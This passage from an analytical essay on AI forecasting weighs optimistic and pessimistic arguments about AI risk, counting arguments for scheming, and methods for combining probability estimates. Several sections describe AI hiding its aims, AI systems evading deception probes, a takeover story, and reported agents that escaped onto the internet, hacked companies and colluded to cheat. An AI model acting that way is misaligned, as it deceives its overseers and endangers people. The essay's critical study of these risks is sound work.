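| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The forecast depends most on the present uplift, so measuring it better would improve the forecast more than any refinement to the rest of the model. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

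The required uplift makes little difference, so the reader can fix it at 20 and keep only two parameters, the present uplift and its doubling time. Other models can be cut down in the same way. METR (2026) mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If no sensible inputs bring a short version close to the full model's answer, the result depends on something the short version leaves out, and the full model's makers should be able to say what it is and what evidence supports it.

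The reader then needs to test the two versions on new data. This means writing down what each implies for the next few quarters, along with the rule for scoring them, and changing neither until the results arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test on which the best models already score near the maximum can't separate two forecasts. Revenue and repeated trials of how much AI speeds up programmers should stay useful for longer. If the full model doesn't predict better than the short one after several rounds, the short one is good enough for dates, and the full one is worth keeping for questions such as what happens if the supply of chips is halved.

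## Applying the same tests to optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI

Someone who knew exactly when AI would outperform people would still not know whether people would be safe afterwards. Both optimists and pessimists have answered that question with short arguments and with long ones.

### Four sample arguments

The short argument for danger, from the original disagreement, is that companies are trying to build agents more capable than people, and nobody can reliably set such agents' aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, draws a much stronger conclusion than a one-in-ten chance. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that very capable AI will probably pursue goals, that these will probably be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build such a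 system with anything like today's methods.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that they can be confident about something so unfamiliar because the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book, quotes two of their examples. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will end up.

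*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is more modest. It assumes only that AI will probably change life very quickly, and that rapid change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the result could be very bad for people, and deliberately gives no probability.

The long version is a takeover story like the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI that has taken over its maker's research hides its real aims, gains control of factories and robots, and then kills everyone with biological weapons.

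Optimists also have a short argument: people have feared many new technologies, and societies have adapted to them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes a version from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He argues that every breakthrough has prompted countermeasures, and that a person's own AI assistant will block manipulation by other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

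Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a longer account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Researchers have to invent a method, firms have to turn it into products, and organisations have to adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage can go only so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades, with people in control throughout. They call a technology "normal" even if its effects are large, and count electricity as one.

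In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials take years. They want to study and reform such bottlenecks, and to make society more resilient instead of relying only on making AI systems safe.

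The extra time that bottlenecks provide helps only if someone uses it. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a step-by-step scenario of how that could happen. In the early 2030s, AI systems as good as the best human researchers start working on how to make AI do what people want. They build probes that detect when a system is deceiving its makers. Some systems learn to hide from the probes, but the probes improve faster. By the time superintelligence arrives, people can trust it to finish the work.

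Alexander considers this the most likely scenario, but he isn't confident in it. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit humanity's future. The combined chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

Optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI are about equally simple on average. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from eight years of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A difference of less than half a premise is no reason to prefer either side.

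### Five questions for each argument

A reader can ask the same five questions about all four arguments. Does the argument rest on a tested law or only on an analogy? Which reference class does it assume? Which premise does the conclusion depend on most? What did its supporters predict that others did not? Would the same form of argument have led to false conclusions in the past?

The answers to the first three questions are in the table. A reader can find the premise that the conclusion depends on most by assuming each premise is false in turn and checking how much of the conclusion still follows.

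| Argument | Law or analogy | Reference class | Premise that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with unreliable aims are dangerous | Analogy, with some support from games | A more capable species meeting a weaker one | Training will not produce safe aims |
| A detailed takeover story | Trend lines up to the takeover, judgment after it | Races between rival powers | AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it |
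| Societies absorb what they fear | Analogy | Feared technologies | People can recover from their mistakes |
| Bottlenecks and gradual correction | Past speeds of adoption, and judgment about the rest | General-purpose technologies such as electricity | People stay in control while AI spreads |

The pessimists' best evidence of successful prediction comes from the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. People who had warned for years that capable agents would do such things unasked deserve some credit. But we can't tell from these incidents whether people could stop a more capable system, and LeCun could say that such failures prompt countermeasures.

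Optimists get little credit for expecting no large effect on employment or growth by late 2026, since most other forecasters did too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were also careful about what counted in their favour. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, they warned that anyone whom the disappointment had nudged towards their view might not have understood that view.

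Kapoor and colleagues have since made a more distinctive claim, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers soon start accepting the papers, that will be evidence against the claim and in favour of the view that AI will take over AI research.

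The short arguments do worst on the last question, because both the optimistic and the pessimistic ones have failed in past cases. "They have always coped" was once true of horses. Railways increased the demand for horses in the 19th century, since goods and passengers had to be carried to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that horses always find new work, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. "The more capable species displaces the weaker one" has also failed many times. Rats, for example, have thrived alongside humans.

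Some objections to any forecasting of AI fail this test. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) answers the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless because nobody can say exactly which operations would produce such a system. Anyone who could, she argues, would already have built one. Häggström replies that this proves too much. In 1900 nobody could say exactly how to build an aeroplane, so the same reasoning would have made it baseless to expect one within ten years.

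### What would play the part of thermodynamics

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, by default, people who build superhuman AI end up losing control of it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this as the "one easy call" they think people can make. If they are right, a simple argument about the endpoint would outperform any detailed model.

Physicists can easily predict that ice will melt in hot water because they can count the possible arrangements of the molecules. The entropy of a system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of ways its molecules can be arranged and k is about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A 10-gram ice cube absorbs about 3,340 joules as it melts. At 273 kelvin, the ice gains 3,340/273 = 12.2 joules per kelvin of entropy, while water at 363 kelvin (90°C) loses 3,340/363 = 9.2. Dividing the net gain of 3 joules per kelvin by k gives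 about 2 × 10²³, so there are e^(2 × 10²³) times as many arrangements with the ice melted as with it frozen.

The count alone would not be enough to support the prediction. It also matters that jostling molecules are no more likely to end up in one of the rare frozen arrangements than in any other, which more than a century of experiments on engines, gases and chemical reactions has confirmed. Similarly, lottery organisers build the machine to give every number the same chance, and anyone can check the record of past draws.

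For AI, the corresponding claim has two parts. The first is that a far more capable agent will get its way when it and a group of people want incompatible things. Games provide some tested support for this. MIRI points out that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest, and an observer could have predicted those later results without predicting a single move. However, the rules of Go are fixed and a move takes no time to carry out, whereas an AI in the real world would need factories, experiments and people's cooperation, all of which are slow.

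The other part is that the agent's aims will be incompatible with human survival. Nobody has a theory like thermodynamics for predicting those aims. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, gives an example of the theory behind the book's claims. Mathematicians knew long before ChatGPT that a logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities, so they could have guessed that it would be a good way to train AI to make predictions. That was a success, but it concerns how to train a good predictor and doesn't tell us what aims a trained system will have.

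According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about AI's aims with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could prove false. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception. This single case proves that a selection process can produce minds with different aims from the one it selected for, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether engineers could prevent it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, contrasts AI with the atmosphere calculation, which rested on well-understood physical laws.

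### Counting possible aims

No tested law predicts what aims an AI will have, so the argument that they will be bad often relies on counting the aims it could have. If only a few are safe for people, the AI seems likely to end up with one of the others.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a version of this argument about scheming (behaving well during training in order to pursue other aims later). It quotes Joe Carlsmith's statement of the argument, according to which a very wide range of aims could give an AI a reason to scheme, while a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific aims to do well in training. There are therefore "more" schemers, the argument goes, and we should expect training to produce one.

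Critics of the counting argument answer with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answers to the rest, so almost none of these functions would get even half of the rest right. If we predicted the network's behavior by counting these functions, we would expect it to fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add.

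Other researchers showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately producing networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to the good network that ordinary training found, so the result of ordinary training evidently doesn't depend simply on which kind of solution is more numerous.

A count also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.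 The question has no answer until you specify how to choose the line. Similarly, a count of the aims an AI could have means little unless you know how likely training is to produce each one.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that proteins can't have evolved because so few possible proteins work. That claim fails because natural selection keeps the proteins that work, and training likewise keeps the behaviour it rewards. But pessimists can accept this, because they worry that training will reward behaviour that differs from what people want.

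Critics of Belrose and Pope replied that a proper count gives more weight to simple functions, because more settings of a network produce them. This weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, but it is less reassuring about scheming. An AI clever enough to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its aim, so training examples can't rule out simple bad aims the way they rule out wrong ways of adding.

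One commenter cited a 2023 experiment that gives both optimists and pessimists some evidence. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but it learned to go right instead because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels fixed the problem. Training had produced the wrong aim, but the researchers could easily correct it once they knew what the examples had left unclear.

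Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting arguments for scheming isn't enough to support so low a figure, which also needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some, but only briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The May 2026 essay grants that counting gives some reason for concern, and is equally sceptical of confident optimism.

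### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk on the podcast, two at a time. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled something else first. The expected shares in the table assume that people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often it came up.

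| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly agree about the present and values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without bugs for a century or more. LeCun expects abilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The two sides fundamentally disagree about how gradually AI will improve, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the track record of past countermeasures is relevant when there is no second chance.

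Language models sorted the arguments, but two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. The speakers are all guests on one podcast, and people may argue differently in public than in private. Still, the intensive 2023 experiment also found that sceptics and worried experts differed mainly over how the world works.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

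Disagreements about causes lead to very different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. They see only three ways to justify one to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but extinction by AI has no reference class. The second is to derive the probability from a theory, but there is none for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which they describe as a feeling dressed up as a number.

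They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide.

They also argue that a good record can't justify the judgments. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

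That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and about 80,000 questions are enough to detect the exaggeration. If the organisers ask only about such rare events, about 800 are enough. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has 800 settled questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the objection still applies to AI.

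They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. This is a good reason not to base a law on a single number, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a government that permits a technology is also acting on an estimate, even if nobody has written it down.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make such estimates themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She argues that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" very differently, and that numbers let them say what would change their minds.

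Her example also shows that numbers let readers find mistakes they couldn't find if a risk were only called "negligible". She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and who gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would raise this estimate to one in a thousand. Those figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total.

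Each side also has a theory about the other's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that risk estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Both suspicions could be correct, but they don't help a reader judge either side's premises.

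Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the same uncertainty means the risk could be high, so the policies should also be good in that case.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

How much any one estimate should influence a decision is a separate question. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two approaches in his 2014 essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each link, and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, a person considers what each of several perspectives implies for the decision and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count.

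The difference matters most when one number is enormous. Suppose extinction would prevent a million billion future lives. Then reducing its probability by one in a billion would save a million lives in expectation, and a sequence thinker who accepts this estimate must rank that reduction above almost everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as one consideration among several, however large the number.

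Both sides of the original disagreement can be sequence thinkers. The short argument and the hundred-parameter model are each a single chain of reasoning, and an error in either can carry through to the decision. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions for this reason. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring and discussing ideas, since other people can see each step and challenge it.

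Cluster thinking can also go wrong. In 1974, Molina and Rowland's warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer rested on a single chain of reasoning. CFCs had been used safely for decades, and they were convenient because they didn't burn or poison anyone. A cluster thinker might have let these considerations outweigh the one sound argument. The weight given to each perspective should therefore depend on how well it applies to the new case. Experience of handling CFCs at ground level didn't show what they would do in the stratosphere.

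### Combining estimates of 1%, 5% and 20%

A decision-maker may still want to combine several forecasters' estimates into one number, which makes sense only if they are all forecasting the same event. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. These may be estimates of different events, in which case averaging them would be meaningless.

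Suppose that three forecasters consider whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and give 1%, 5% and 20%. The ordinary average is

(1% + 5% + 20%) / 3 = 8.7%

The main alternative is to average the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the three odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 20/80. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

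(1/99 × 5/95 × 20/80)^(1/3) ≈ 0.051

Converting back gives 0.051/1.051, or about 4.9%.

The ordinary average is appropriate if the three figures come from rival theories and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. If three aircraft have crash risks of 1%, 5% and 20%, someone who boards one at random faces a risk of 8.7%. If one theory seems more likely than the others, it should get more weight.

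Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if the forecasters agree about how the world works and differ only through independent errors of judgment. Someone may be as likely to make the odds four times too high as four times too low, and such errors cancel in a geometric mean but not in an ordinary one. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double, so it doesn't matter whether the forecasters combine their odds before or after seeing the evidence.

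Each method has a weakness, as the table shows.

| Estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 8.5% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 0.24% |

A single extreme estimate can dominate either kind of average. A high estimate did this to the ordinary average with the reference classes, and a tiny estimate can do it to the geometric mean, even though tiny estimates are the least precise.

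Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is right, a decision-maker also has to allow for the less likely worlds where the risk is much higher. Two of the three aircraft have a risk of 5% or less, but a passenger who chooses among them at random faces an average risk of 8.7%.

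Neither method can correct an assumption that all the forecasters share. Suppose all three multiplied by a 50% chance that AI will surpass people this century, but the right figure is 90%. Their estimates should then have been 1.8%, 9% and 36%, which raises the ordinary average to 15.6% and the geometric mean of odds to about 9%. No one could have detected the mistake from the original three numbers.

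Adding forecasters doesn't solve this. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n forecasters is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance to 67% of a single forecast's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. Many people who estimate the risk from AI have read the same books and essays, so their errors are probably correlated.

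### Decisions that hold across the range

Often nobody needs to choose between 4.9% and 8.7%. If a safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and the catastrophe would do harm L, the measure is worth its cost when

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The table works it out for three measures, using invented figures.

| Measure | Cost as a share of the harm | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at |
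|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 1%, 5% and 20% |
| A long pause in development | 0.7% | 10% | 7% | 20% only |
| A permanent ban | 20% | 80% | 25% | None of them |

All three forecasters should support the testing and oppose the ban, so they can settle those two questions without agreeing on a probability. Only the decision on the pause depends on the method used to combine their estimates, because the ordinary average is above 7% and the geometric mean of odds is below it. For some measures, the break-even probability is zero. For example, protecting power stations better against hackers might pay for itself even if AI never attacked one. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of policy in mind.

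A measure that is worthwhile at every risk estimate in the range may still be far from sufficient. If the true risk is 20%, the testing in the table reduces it only to 19%. Someone who supports testing because everyone can agree on it should also ask what else would be needed if the highest estimate is right.

The share of risk removed, r, is as uncertain as the probability, p, and could be negative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely, no estimate of p could justify the pause on these grounds. But people can investigate at least part of r without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, a developer could plant known faults in an AI model and count how many outside testers find.
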